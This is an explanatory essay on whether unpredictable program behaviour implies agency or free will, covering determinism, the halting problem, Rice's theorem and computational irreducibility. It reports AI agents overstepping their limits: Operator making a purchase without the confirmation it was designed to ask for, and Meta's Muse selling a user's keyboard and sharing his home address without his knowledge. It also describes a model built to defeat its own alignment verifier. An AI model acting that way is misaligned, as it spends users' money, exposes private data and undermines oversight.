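# Whether unpredictable software behaviour implies agency or choice

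## The question and the ideas it needs

Computer programs often do things that even their programmers did not foresee. Some of this unpredictability comes from missing information. Some is provably unavoidable, because no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and some processes have outcomes that nobody can find faster than by running them. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether such unpredictability is related to agency, meaning the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, or to choice and free will. They draw on the theory of computation, which grew out of Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, and on a much older dispute over whether a person can act freely if earlier causes determine everything they do. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) connected the two in *A Turing test for free will*, arguing that people feel free because they cannot compute their own decisions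 in advance.

### Three programs that surprise their users

A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long stream of digits that looks like the results of rolling a fair die. The user cannot guess the next digit, but anyone who has the program and the seed can work out the whole stream in advance. The digits surprise the user only because the user lacks information.

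Having the facts helps less in predicting a chess engine. Its programmer may have all the code and still be unable to predict its next move without running it or doing a search of similar size. After the engine moves, though, analysis will usually find a reason for the move.

A third kind of surprise came in February 2025 from Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on a user's behalf. A Washington Post columnist, whose piece the NZ Herald reprinted, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his grocery logins, not thinking about the fact that this also gave it access to his saved credit cards. He then walked away from the computer and learned from a phone alert that he had just bought eggs. They cost $13.19, more than double the price at another shop Operator had already found, and fees and a tip brought the bill to $31.43, according to the AI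 Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and said that Operator had made a mistake. People don't describe a stream of digits as deciding anything, but the columnist wrote of a "rogue computer making an autonomous decision".

There are similar stories about newer agents. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 Meta's agent Muse agreed to sell a Toronto man's keyboard, gave the buyer his home address and sent a message that he was there, all without his knowledge. How people describe such events has financial consequences. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that companies were still negotiating liability one by one, with no standard for a purchase that the user never asked for.

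### Programs, states and machines

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step. Its state is everything the machine holds at a given moment that affects the next step, such as the values in memory and the current place in the list. In a deterministic program, the present state and the input determine the next state, so two copies that start in the same state and receive the same input will always behave the same way. A randomised program also uses a source of chance at some steps, so two copies can behave differently even with the same starting state and input.

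In practice, it is easy to make a program that relies on chance deterministic. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Manuel Blum and Lenore Blum (2022) describe a formal model of a conscious mind that originally relied on chance. To place it in a deterministic world, they gave it a pseudorandom generator and a seed. Because the machine has a finite lifetime, the generator can supply all the "randomness" it needs.

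Theorists prove things about all programs at once by studying Turing machines, which are very simple but can carry out any computation that any known programming language can express. A Turing machine has a tape as long as the work requires, divided into squares that each hold a symbol or a blank. A head reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules governs it. For a given state and symbol, a rule specifies what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and whether to halt or enter a particular state. Two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. When the machine reads a stroke, it leaves it, moves right and stays in the same state; when it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and halts. If the second rule is changed so that the machine leaves the blank, moves right and stays in the same state, it never halts.

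A machine's table of rules is text, so another machine can receive it as data. Given the description of any machine d and an input k, a universal machine follows d's steps on k and gives the same answer, d(k), or runs for ever if d would. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory. One way to predict a program is therefore to run a copy of it on faster hardware. A program can also receive its own description as data. Lloyd uses this in his account of "deciders", machines that answer yes-or-no questions, including questions about what they themselves will decide. He assumes that a Turing machine can simulate the laws of physics, and on that assumption a dog that must fight or flee is also a decider.

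### Undetermined, unpredictable, unexplained, uncontrolled

People who call a program's behaviour surprising may mean any of four things. The behaviour may be undetermined, meaning that the earlier state and the rules allowed more than one outcome. It may be unpredictable, meaning that some observer could not say beforehand what would happen. It may be that nobody can explain why it happened, or that nobody could steer or stop it.

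Determinism and predictability are the easiest of these ideas to confuse. According to *Causal Determinism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinism holds if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that comes after. Determinism therefore concerns the world and its laws, whereas prediction is something an observer does, with limited knowledge and time, about a particular question and to a particular precision. Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated determinism in 1820 by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position and could predict the whole future, and Karl Popper later defined determinism in terms of predictability. *Causal Determinism* rejects equating the two and finds no logical connection between them for finite observers.

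The physicist Mark Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, uses a fairground automaton to show that a deterministic machine can be unpredictable to an onlooker. When someone inserts a coin, the automaton pours a cup of tea and then drinks it or leaves it. In the simplest version it always drinks. A cog that flips a lever at every coin makes it drink every other time, and adding a slower cog that flips the same lever at every seventh coin is enough to baffle a casual onlooker. Ten cogs with ten settings each give ten billion internal states, and a cog that acts once in 999,983 turns would make the automaton seem spontaneous. An engineer who can see the cogs can still predict whether it will drink each cup. Hadley then replaces the cogs with a quantum source of true chance and seals the box. From outside, nobody could in practice distinguish this box from the clockwork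 one, so long as the clockwork is complicated compared with the number of cups observed.

Behaviour can also be undetermined yet perfectly predictable. One standard sorting program picks an item from a list at random, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and repeats this on each side. The random picks change the steps the program takes, but it produces the same sorted list every time.

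Explanation and control vary independently of these two. A clerk may know that a program crashes on every file above a certain size without knowing why, and a physicist can explain how a die landed even though she could not have predicted it. A lottery machine is unpredictable by design, yet its operator decides which numbers go in and when it runs. A program that deletes one file a minute is predictable, but someone locked out of the computer can't stop it. The three programs described at the start differ on all of these points.

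| Program | Undetermined? | Unpredictable? | Unexplained? | Uncontrolled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom generator | No | To anyone without the seed | No | No |
| Chess engine | Not in its basic form | To a player who cannot match its search | Often at first, seldom after analysis | No; it can only offer legal moves |
| Operator buying eggs | Public accounts leave this open | To its user, though its makers had foreseen unwanted purchases as a type | Yes, when OpenAI answered the columnist | In part; the confirmation step failed |

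### Agency, goals, choice and free will

An agent, in the broad sense used in most of the literature, is a system that uses information about its surroundings to direct its behaviour at goals. A goal is the outcome that the behaviour serves, and theorists disagree about what it takes for a machine to have one. Choice requires a more specific process that represents several options, compares them and selects one. Free will is a separate concept, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes as a significant kind of control over one's actions. Many philosophers treat it as a condition of moral responsibility.

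One can grant some of these and withhold others. Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics, and conclude that no animal or machine has it. They define the exercise of free will as choosing the option one believes is most useful, and hold that any machine with the architecture they describe can do that, for instance when it chooses between two chess moves. Few philosophers would accept such a demanding definition of free will, but the example shows that a disagreement about machines can be largely about which word to use.

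Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two main arguments for incompatibilism. The first is that a person acts freely only if they could have done otherwise, and under determinism the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. The second is that a free act must originate in the agent, a condition called sourcehood, and an agent is not the ultimate source of an act if causes from before the agent's birth were already sufficient for it.

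Thomas Hobbes and later compatibilists answered that freedom means doing what one wants without hindrance, and that "she could have done otherwise" means only that she would have, had she wanted to. Cases like Danielle's raised a problem for this analysis. Danielle has a condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. When her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, she happily picks up the black one. She would have taken the blond one if she had wanted to, yet it seems plain that she was not able to. Many compatibilists have since stopped requiring that a person could have done otherwise, following Harry Frankfurt's 1969 argument that someone can be responsible without having alternatives. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 59% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, against 19% for libertarianism (the incompatibilist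 view that people do have free will) and 11% for the view that there is no free will.

### Why randomness alone does not seem to give freedom

Some thinkers have appealed to chance to defend free will against determinism. Epicurus may have had this in mind when he proposed that atoms occasionally swerve. In 1928 the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced that quantum theory had removed science's objection to free will, and the physicist A. H. Compton proposed that the brain might amplify tiny quantum events into decisions. Lloyd recounts that both men later retreated from these views. He points out that when people toss a coin because they cannot make up their minds, the coin determines the outcome instead of them.

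Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will, turned this thought into an argument that Seth Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* lays out in three steps. If indeterminism matters to freedom, it must be because free acts have to be undetermined. But if an act is undetermined, how the agent acts is a matter of chance. And if it is a matter of chance, the agent hardly has free will. Shabo illustrates the worry with a device that uses quantum events to light either a red lamp or a white one, with equal probability. When Clara turns the key, it is up to her whether a lamp lights, but not which one. Suppose that her decision to turn the key was also undetermined, with even odds. If the world were wound back to the moment before the decision and replayed several hundred times, she would turn the key in about half of the replays, and nothing about her beforehand would differ between those and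 the rest. It is then hard to say how the decision was any more up to her than the colour of the lamp.

Laura Ekstrom objects that "chance" changes its meaning during the argument. If it means a probability below one, undetermined acts are chancy, but chancy acts are not obviously unfree, since an act with a probability below one can still carry out a plan. If it means happening without purpose, chancy acts may well be unfree, but undetermined acts need not be chancy. In *On Freedom's Mystery*, René van Woudenberg (2020) tries four meanings (unpredictable, without a determining cause, outside the agent's control, unintended) and finds none on which both steps of the argument hold. Several of his verdicts assume that people act freely, which a sceptic would not concede. Shabo replies to Ekstrom that the argument needs only the absence of any good account of how Clara's decision differs from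 the lamp, not a strict proof of incompatibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a libertarian proposal by Alfred Mele that confines chance to an early stage, where it affects which beliefs come to mind, and lets the agent's judgement settle the decision. Other libertarian accounts put chance in the decision itself but require that the agent's reasons cause the decision. Libertarians and compatibilists therefore disagree about whether freedom needs chance, but largely agree that chance is not enough. Adding a quantum random number generator to a sorting program would not make the program free on either view.

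### Three readings of the inference

Unpredictability is different from randomness, and the argument about Clara does not settle the question of unpredictability. Lloyd holds that the unpredictability of our own decisions creates the impression of free will. Blum and Blum reply that the impression comes from recognising that we have options and must keep computing to choose among them. They disagree about what causes the impression, but people often also make the stronger claim that unpredictable behaviour bears on whether a system really is an agent. "Nobody could have predicted that, so it must have decided for itself" can mean at least three things.

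The claim that unpredictability implies agency can mean that unpredictability is sufficient for agency, so that whatever is unpredictable is an agent. A single unpredictable system that is clearly not an agent would refute this. The claim can also mean that unpredictability is necessary for agency, so that nothing predictable is an agent, which a single predictable agent would refute. Or it can mean that unpredictability is evidence of agency, in the sense that agents are unpredictable more often than other things are. In symbols, P(U | A) is greater than P(U | not A), where U is "the system is unpredictable" and A is "the system is an agent". No single case refutes this third reading. How much a surprise should raise anyone's confidence that a system is an agent depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and on how likely agency was to begin with.

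To complete each reading, we need to specify who fails to predict the software and what question about it they fail to answer. We also need to define "agency", since a claim that is true of having goals may be false of choosing or of free will. The evidential reading is the weakest of the three. If unpredictability were sufficient for agency, no non-agent would be unpredictable, so P(U | not A) would be zero. If it were necessary, every agent would be unpredictable, so P(U | A) would be one. Either way, except in limiting cases such as a world in which everything is unpredictable, an unpredictable system would be more likely than average to be an agent. But unpredictability could be evidence of agency even if it were neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

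## Undecidability: questions about programs that no algorithm always answers

People who argue that software is unpredictable in principle, and not merely to its users, usually appeal to a theorem about whether programs stop. A program that only prints one word clearly stops, and one whose only instruction is to repeat itself clearly runs forever, but many others are hard to judge. The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that takes any program and any input and correctly determines whether the program will eventually halt on that input. No such algorithm exists. Alan Turing proved a closely related result in the 1930s, and the logician Martin Davis gave the problem its name in the 1950s. A class of yes-or-no questions like this one, for which no single algorithm always gives the right answer, is called undecidable.

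Running a program will eventually show that it halts, if it does, but won't show that it never will. A program still running after a year may halt the next day or run forever.

### The diagonal proof

The proof assumes that the algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. Call it H. Given the text of a program and an input, H always finishes, outputs either "halts" or "runs for ever", and is never wrong. Anyone who had H could use it to write another program, C (for "contrary"), which takes the text of some program p as its input and works like this:

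1. C uses H to find out whether p halts when p's input is its own text.
2. If H outputs "halts", C goes into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs for ever", C halts.

When C runs on its own text, it first uses H to determine whether C halts on that input. If H outputs "halts", C loops for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", C halts. Either output is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H is never wrong. The rest of C is easy to write, so H cannot exist.

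Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because C does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal of a table like the one below. Each row shows what one program does when given the text of each program in turn. The entries are invented, and the diagonal is in bold.

| | Text of P1 | Text of P2 | Text of P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **halts** | runs for ever | halts |
| P2 | halts | **halts** | runs for ever |
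| P3 | runs for ever | halts | **runs for ever** |
| C | runs for ever | runs for ever | halts |

C differs from P1 in the first column, from P2 in the second, and so on through an endless list of all programs, so C cannot be on the list. But if H existed, C would be a program and would have to be on the list. Therefore H cannot exist.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result beyond halting in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He proved that every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable. What a program computes is the output, if any, that it gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

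The theorem covers properties such as "returns the square of any number". It does not cover "contains fewer than a hundred instructions", which concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting. It also leaves out "finishes within a thousand steps on the input 5", which depends on how the program works and can be checked by running it on that input for a thousand steps.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that a tester could always determine whether a program computes squares. For any program A and input i, we can write a program t that takes a number n, runs A on i, ignores the result, and returns n². This program computes squares if A halts on i, and otherwise never returns anything. Applying the tester to the text of t would therefore reveal whether A halts on i, which no algorithm can always do.

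The same argument works for other properties of a program's behaviour. Suppose a program that never returns anything lacks the property (if it has it, use the opposite property). Take any program that has the property, and let t run A on i and then behave like that program. Then t has the property exactly when A halts on i, so a tester for the property would also solve the halting problem.

If being an agent depends only on what a program computes, Rice's theorem applies to agency too, and no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into agents and non-agents. No algorithm can always recognise payroll programs either, so this limit is not specific to agency.

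### A loop that looks for an odd perfect number

A number is perfect if its divisors, including the number itself, add up to exactly twice the number. The first is 6, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, and the next is 28. Every perfect number that anyone has found is even. This short program looks for an odd one:

```
n = 1
while the divisors of n do not add up to 2n:
    n = n + 2
halt
```

The program halts if an odd perfect number exists and runs for ever if none does. Predicting which will happen requires settling whether such a number exists, a question more than 2,000 years old, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Open a New Front on an Ancient Number Problem* (2020). The question was still open in September 2026, when *Strongly Pseudoperfect Numbers* (2026) showed that one possible way of ruling such numbers out fails.

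Nobody can run the loop long enough to find an odd perfect number. *Certified Minimal-Prime Branch Closures for Odd Perfect Numbers* (2026) cites a proof by Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao that any odd perfect number is larger than 10^1500. A computer that tested 10^18 odd numbers a second would need more than 10^1480 seconds to reach 10^1500, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

Mathematicians instead reason about what an odd perfect number would have to be like. Ochem and Zelinsky (2026), in *On odd perfect numbers with exactly one even exponent greater than 2*, show that if all but one of the even exponents in such a number's prime factorisation are 2, the number would have to be divisible by 3 multiplied by itself 23 billion times. Pace Nielsen, who has worked on the problem for much of his career, thinks there are probably no odd perfect numbers. If someone proves him right,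 we will know, without running the loop, that it never halts.

### Classes of questions and single cases

The loop is hard to predict, but that does not make it undecidable. Undecidability is a property of classes of questions. A single program with a single input has one correct answer, and some trivial algorithm outputs it. Imagine one program that prints "halts" whatever the question, and another that always prints "runs for ever". One of them is right about the odd perfect number loop, although nobody yet knows which. (Logicians also call a single statement undecidable when a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute it, which is a different idea.)

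Some individual cases that look hopeless are eventually settled. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical questions that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. For half of them, the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics. The collection also includes 90 unsolved problems, 38 of which resemble the loop in that finding one finite object would settle them in one direction. One is whether a box can have whole-number lengths for all its edges and diagonals.

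A question about a single program can be undecidable if the program's input varies. For example, no algorithm can determine for every input whether a universal machine will halt, because the input can describe any other program. This may be why people take the theorems to show that particular machines are unpredictable. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) infers from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". But a computer can easily tell from the text of the program "print 7" that it will print 7. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* likewise argues from undecidability that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably. The theorems imply that any given method of predicting a universal machine's behaviour fails on some inputs, but not that anyone will ever use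 those inputs or that the failures will concern anything the machine's users care about.

Although every predictor fails on some program, no single program makes every predictor fail, because one of the two trivial programs above is right about any given program. An outsider can predict even the contrary program. Suppose a predictor never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. When someone runs its contrary program on that program's own text, the predictor can give no answer, since either answer would be wrong. The contrary program then waits for ever, so anyone who has followed the argument knows that it will never halt.

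### Success in most cases, and finite memory

An algorithm that cannot answer a question about every program may still answer it for almost all of them. Lloyd notes that few short programs run for a very long time and then halt, and that better prediction algorithms can lower the failure rate, though never to zero. In practice, automatic tools have proved that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish, and some programming languages leave out features that would make such proofs difficult. A checker can also be useful even if it rejects some good programs, as long as it never accepts a bad one.

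The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine whose entire state fits into n bits has at most 2^n states. If it is deterministic and gets no new input, within 2^n steps it must either halt or return to a state it has already been in. In the second case it will repeat the same cycle forever. A larger computer could therefore decide whether the machine halts by running it and counting the steps. For a machine with three bits, eight steps are enough. For one with a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, the count could be more than 300,000 digits long.

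Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, add that checking the larger computer would take a still larger one, and so on without end. So real computers escape undecidability in the strict sense, but this rarely helps anyone predict what they will do.

### Prediction within a time limit

Adding a time limit to the diagonal argument brings it closer to real machines. Suppose every program has T steps to answer yes or no, where T may grow with the length of the program and its input, and a program that hasn't answered by then counts as answering no. An algorithm can then decide what any program answers by running it for T steps. But Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that there is a limit to how quickly any method can answer all such questions.

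Lloyd gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a program F could always work out within T steps what any program outputs within T steps. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program, uses F to find what that program outputs when given its own text, and outputs the opposite. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so G also finishes within T steps and F must be right about it. But when G receives its own text, it outputs the opposite of F's answer. So F cannot exist, and any general method for predicting what programs do within T steps must sometimes take longer than T. The extra time needed is limited, since the reversed answers can be computed in a number of steps proportional to T². Exact statements of the theorem also allow a little time for work such as copying the text.

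The words "general" and "sometimes" limit the theorem. Anyone who reads a program that counts to a billion and then answers yes can see the answer at once, and a method designed only for counting programs could predict all of them quickly. Even a general method might be fast on nearly every program that people write. The theorem is also about the number of steps, not seconds, so a predictor with faster hardware may still finish first.

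Lloyd, who applies these theorems to decisions, sometimes omits their qualifications. He writes at one point that knowing a decision in advance takes at least as much effort as making it, but the theorem does not support this as a claim about every decision.

### Tiles and cells

Undecidable questions also arise about things that nobody would call agents, such as square tiles with a colour on each edge. The tiles come in a finite number of designs, with unlimited copies of each, and touching edges must match in colour. In 1966 Robert Berger proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a given set of designs can cover an infinite plane.

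The proof makes the tiles imitate a Turing machine. Each row represents the machine's tape at one moment, and the colours force the row above to represent the next moment. No tile fits above a row in which the machine has halted. Given a first row that represents the machine's starting position, the rows can continue upwards without end only if the machine runs for ever. Berger proved the harder result that the problem stays undecidable when no first row is given.

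Rule 110 is another example. In this cellular automaton, each cell in a row is either on or off, and all the cells update together by a fixed rule. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can always tell whether a given pattern of cells will ever appear.

The tiles and cells have no goals, so undecidability is not sufficient for agency, even on a very loose definition of an agent. Undecidability arises in these systems because they can imitate a general-purpose computer, which does not require goals.

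### Programs built to halt

Work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, gives a reason to doubt that undecidability is necessary for agency. Melo and colleagues imagine a "judge", a function that approves or rejects an output given the input that produced it. A system counts as aligned if the judge would approve its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can always determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned. The paper illustrates this with a version of the contrary program, a model that runs the verifier on its own code and produces a bad output if the verifier approves the model.

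One solution is to build systems that are certain to halt instead of trying to verify arbitrary programs. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes. If the input is L bits long, the network's output can in principle be checked for all 2^L inputs. This soon becomes impossible in practice, because 300 bits, or fewer than forty characters of text, allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. It takes less computation to run a checking program on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a safe default.

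Loops can undo the guarantee. A language model generates text piece by piece until it produces a marker that ends the text. It might never produce one, so developers set a maximum length. An agent built on the model adds an outer loop that calls the model repeatedly, and this loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole system, or an internal variable that eventually forces it into a final state. They also propose a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any possible reward. The penalty seems weaker than the counter because it works only if the system pursues the reward its designers specified, which is part of what a verifier would need to establish.

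For programs guaranteed to halt, alignment is decidable in general only if the inputs are limited too. For example, a program could take a number k, run another program for k steps, and produce a forbidden output only if the other program has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but determining whether it will ever produce the forbidden output requires solving the halting problem for the other program. When inputs have a maximum length, as in the L-bit network, alignment is decidable, though Melo and colleagues stress that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

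Suppose engineers limit how much input a shopping agent like Operator can receive and add a counter that shuts it down after a hundred years' worth of steps. Whether it would ever make a particular purchase is then decidable, even if nobody has the computing power to work out the answer. Unless the input limit interferes, the agent will behave for the next century exactly as it would have without these changes. If agency required undecidability, the agent would have lost its agency when the engineers made them.

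## Computational irreducibility: processes with no shortcut

A computer may be certain to answer a question but take a very long time to do so. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram thinks this is true of questions about most complicated processes, including some with very simple rules. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to work out what it will do is, in effect, to perform the same computation. He believes irreducibility is why human will appears to be free. Most of his evidence comes from rows of cells called cellular automata, such as Rule 110.

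### Rule 30 and a near twin

In Wolfram's simplest automata, each cell is black (1) or white (0). The colour of a cell in the next row depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. A rule gives a result for each of the eight possible colour combinations of those three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading its eight results as a binary number. For Rule 30 the results are 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

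| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 158 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we start Rule 30 with one black cell in an endless white row. The next row is 111. To find the row after that, we add white cells on both sides, giving 0011100, and look up each group of three. The groups 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100 give 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1.

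```
          Rule 30       Rule 158
row 0        1             1
row 1       111           111
row 2      11001         11101
row 3     1101111       1110011
row 4    110010001     111011101
```

Rule 158 differs from Rule 30 in only one entry, but it has an obvious shortcut. Each even-numbered row n consists of the block 1110 repeated n/2 times, followed by a 1. The odd rows are just as regular, as Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, so anyone can write down row 1,000,000 without working out the rows before it. Some shortcuts are harder to spot. Under Rule 90, a cell after 1,024 steps is black exactly when only one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start.

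Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 30. Its central column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks like a series of coin tosses. The first billion cells include 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white, according to Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019). Finding the nth cell by running the rule takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether every method must take at least on the order of n steps. Even a proof that it must would leave room for a large shortcut, because running the rule to the millionth cell takes about a trillion updates and the proven minimum would be on the order of a million steps.

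Two papers from September 2026 made progress on Rule 30 but left the prize questions open. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* concerns whether a column can stay one colour for ever. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* rules out some simple shortcuts. It shows that a machine with a fixed number of states would need at least 8,191 of them to read the binary digits of n, starting from the last, and output the colour of the nth cell of the central column. For some other automata, two states are enough because the cell's colour depends only on whether n has an odd or even number of 1s in binary.

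Rule 30 can, however, be run slightly faster. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) build a larger table that jumps several rows at once. Jumping two rows requires looking at five cells instead of three, and jumping three rows requires seven. Each extra row makes the table four times as large, so the best jump grows only as fast as log n, and the total time falls from the order of n² to n²/log n. The gain is mostly theoretical. They estimate that a program jumping 27 rows at a time would need a 4.5-petabyte table and about 60 years to overtake a well-optimised ordinary program. Still, because some speedup is possible, irreducibility has to mean that no substantially faster method exists.

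### The principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram bases his claims about irreducibility on a broader conjecture, the principle of computational equivalence. It holds that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. If so, someone trying to predict such a process can't use a more powerful kind of computation than the process itself does. In *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi summarises the central part of the principle as the claim that any process that settles into neither a constant nor an oscillating pattern is a universal machine. That wording is too broad, because the exception for simple behaviour has to include nested patterns too. Rule 90, for example, can produce endless nested triangles, which neither settle nor oscillate, and yet it has a shortcut.

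Mathematicians have proved that some very simple systems are universal. Besides Rule 110, which Cook proved universal, the best-known example is a Turing machine with two states and three colours. Alex Smith proved it universal in 2007 and won a prize from Wolfram, whose organisation presents the result as new evidence for the principle. But nobody has proved that nearly all complicated-looking processes are universal, or even that Rule 30 is. Wolfram's extension of the principle to natural processes is also a conjecture.

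Universality doesn't guarantee irreducibility either. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 could run something as easy to predict as the program that counts to a billion and answers yes. Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine on all inputs by more than a factor of about log² n. But they assume a machine that runs other programs with little delay. Rule 110 is much slower than the machines it simulates, so the result does not apply to it directly.

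### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Wolfram did not define irreducibility exactly. One could require that every way of finding row n pass through all the earlier rows, but this is too strict. A program could store each row with its first cell reversed and correct that cell at the end. It would never pass through the real rows, but nobody would call this a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow methods that follow nearly the same path. Their definition applies to any function f that gives a result for each whole number n, such as row n of an automaton:

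1. An enumerating machine finds f(n) by computing f(1), f(2) and so on in order. Let T(n) be the time that the fastest such machine takes, ignoring constant factors. It spends T(n)/n steps on each value on average.
2. A machine approximates an enumerating machine if it produces, in order, pieces of data from which one fixed program can recover f(1), f(2) and so on. Each recovery must take a negligible time compared with T(n)/n.
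3. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n approximates an enumerating machine.

The words "for all n" are essential, because the fastest program for any single n is one that simply prints the answer.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if f is irreducible, no machine can compute it faster than T(n) by more than a constant factor. Suppose some machine did. Since f is irreducible, the machine must produce the data described in step 2. We could pause it at each piece, recover and record the corresponding value, and let it continue. This would give us an enumerating machine that took barely longer than the original and was therefore faster than the fastest enumerating machine, which is impossible.

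The 2011 definition allows so little recovery time that a program storing every row of Rule 30 in reversed colours would count as taking a different path, because reversing all the colours in a row takes about as long as computing the row. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) solves this problem by allowing a recovery time of the same order as T(n)/n, but the proof above needs the stricter limit. In *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023), Krumm and Müller remark that so many choices of detail went into the definition that it is unclear how many functions satisfy it.

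It is also hard to prove that any particular process is irreducible, because a proof has to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rules 30 and 110 only as candidates, and *Explaining Emergence* says that a proof for Rule 110 is still missing. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), Wolfram covers the unknown methods by examining every Turing machine up to a certain size, but a larger machine might still be faster.

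### Counting bacteria

Tabatabaei Ghomi accepts much of Wolfram's picture for the sake of argument and asks what it would imply about prediction. He imagines a bacterium whose descendants all divide in two every generation and never die, and compares three algorithms for finding the population after n generations.

| Algorithm | Method | Operations | After 64 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds one for every bacterium in every generation | 2^n − 1 | About 1.8 × 10^19 |
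| B | Doubles the total in every generation | n | 64 |
| C | Finds 2^n by repeated squaring | About log n | 6 |

Algorithm C skips the intermediate generations. Even if C didn't exist, B could still be used to predict the result of A, so the lack of a formula that skips steps doesn't make a process unpredictable.

Repeated squaring also rules out one of Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates for computational irreducibility, the function that gives 2^n in decimal digits. With the best multiplication methods, a Turing machine can compute 2^n this way in only a little more than n steps, whereas writing out all the earlier powers takes on the order of n² steps. The machine can't match the log n in the table because squaring a long number takes it many steps.

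Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only if predictions must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. If irreducibility is a form of the halting problem, it rules out a single method that works for every case, but not several methods that each work for many cases. If it concerns how running time grows, as it does for Zwirn and Delahaye, it doesn't guarantee unpredictability over short periods. For example, he describes a version of B that does extra work in every generation. Its running time still grows in proportion to n, but the original B always finishes first, and even A is faster for about the first ten generations.

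His argument about precision starts from problems that are hard to solve exactly, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. He cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10^62 centuries to do this for 100 towns. The estimate applies only to methods that check every route, and practical programs have found exact answers for far more towns. Finding a route that is nearly the shortest is easier still. He reports that even an amoeba can do this, in time proportional to the number of towns.

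Scientists and forecasters rarely need perfect predictions. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with the Brier score, which measures the error in probabilistic forecasts. Zero is a perfect score, and two is the worst possible when forecasting rain or no rain. If two forecasters are each right on six days out of ten, the one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48 and the one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66. Both are useful to some degree, though neither is right every day.

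He is right that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability in this everyday sense, but his argument does not show that irreducible processes are predictable. Someone still has to find a good approximation, or a method that works for the cases people care about, and there may not be one.

### Predicting blocks of cells

The best evidence that approximations often exist comes from *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), in which the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the 256 rules. They grouped the cells into blocks and gave each block a single, less detailed state. This coarse-graining succeeded only if running the original rule and then simplifying the result gave exactly the same answer as simplifying the starting row and then running the simpler rule.

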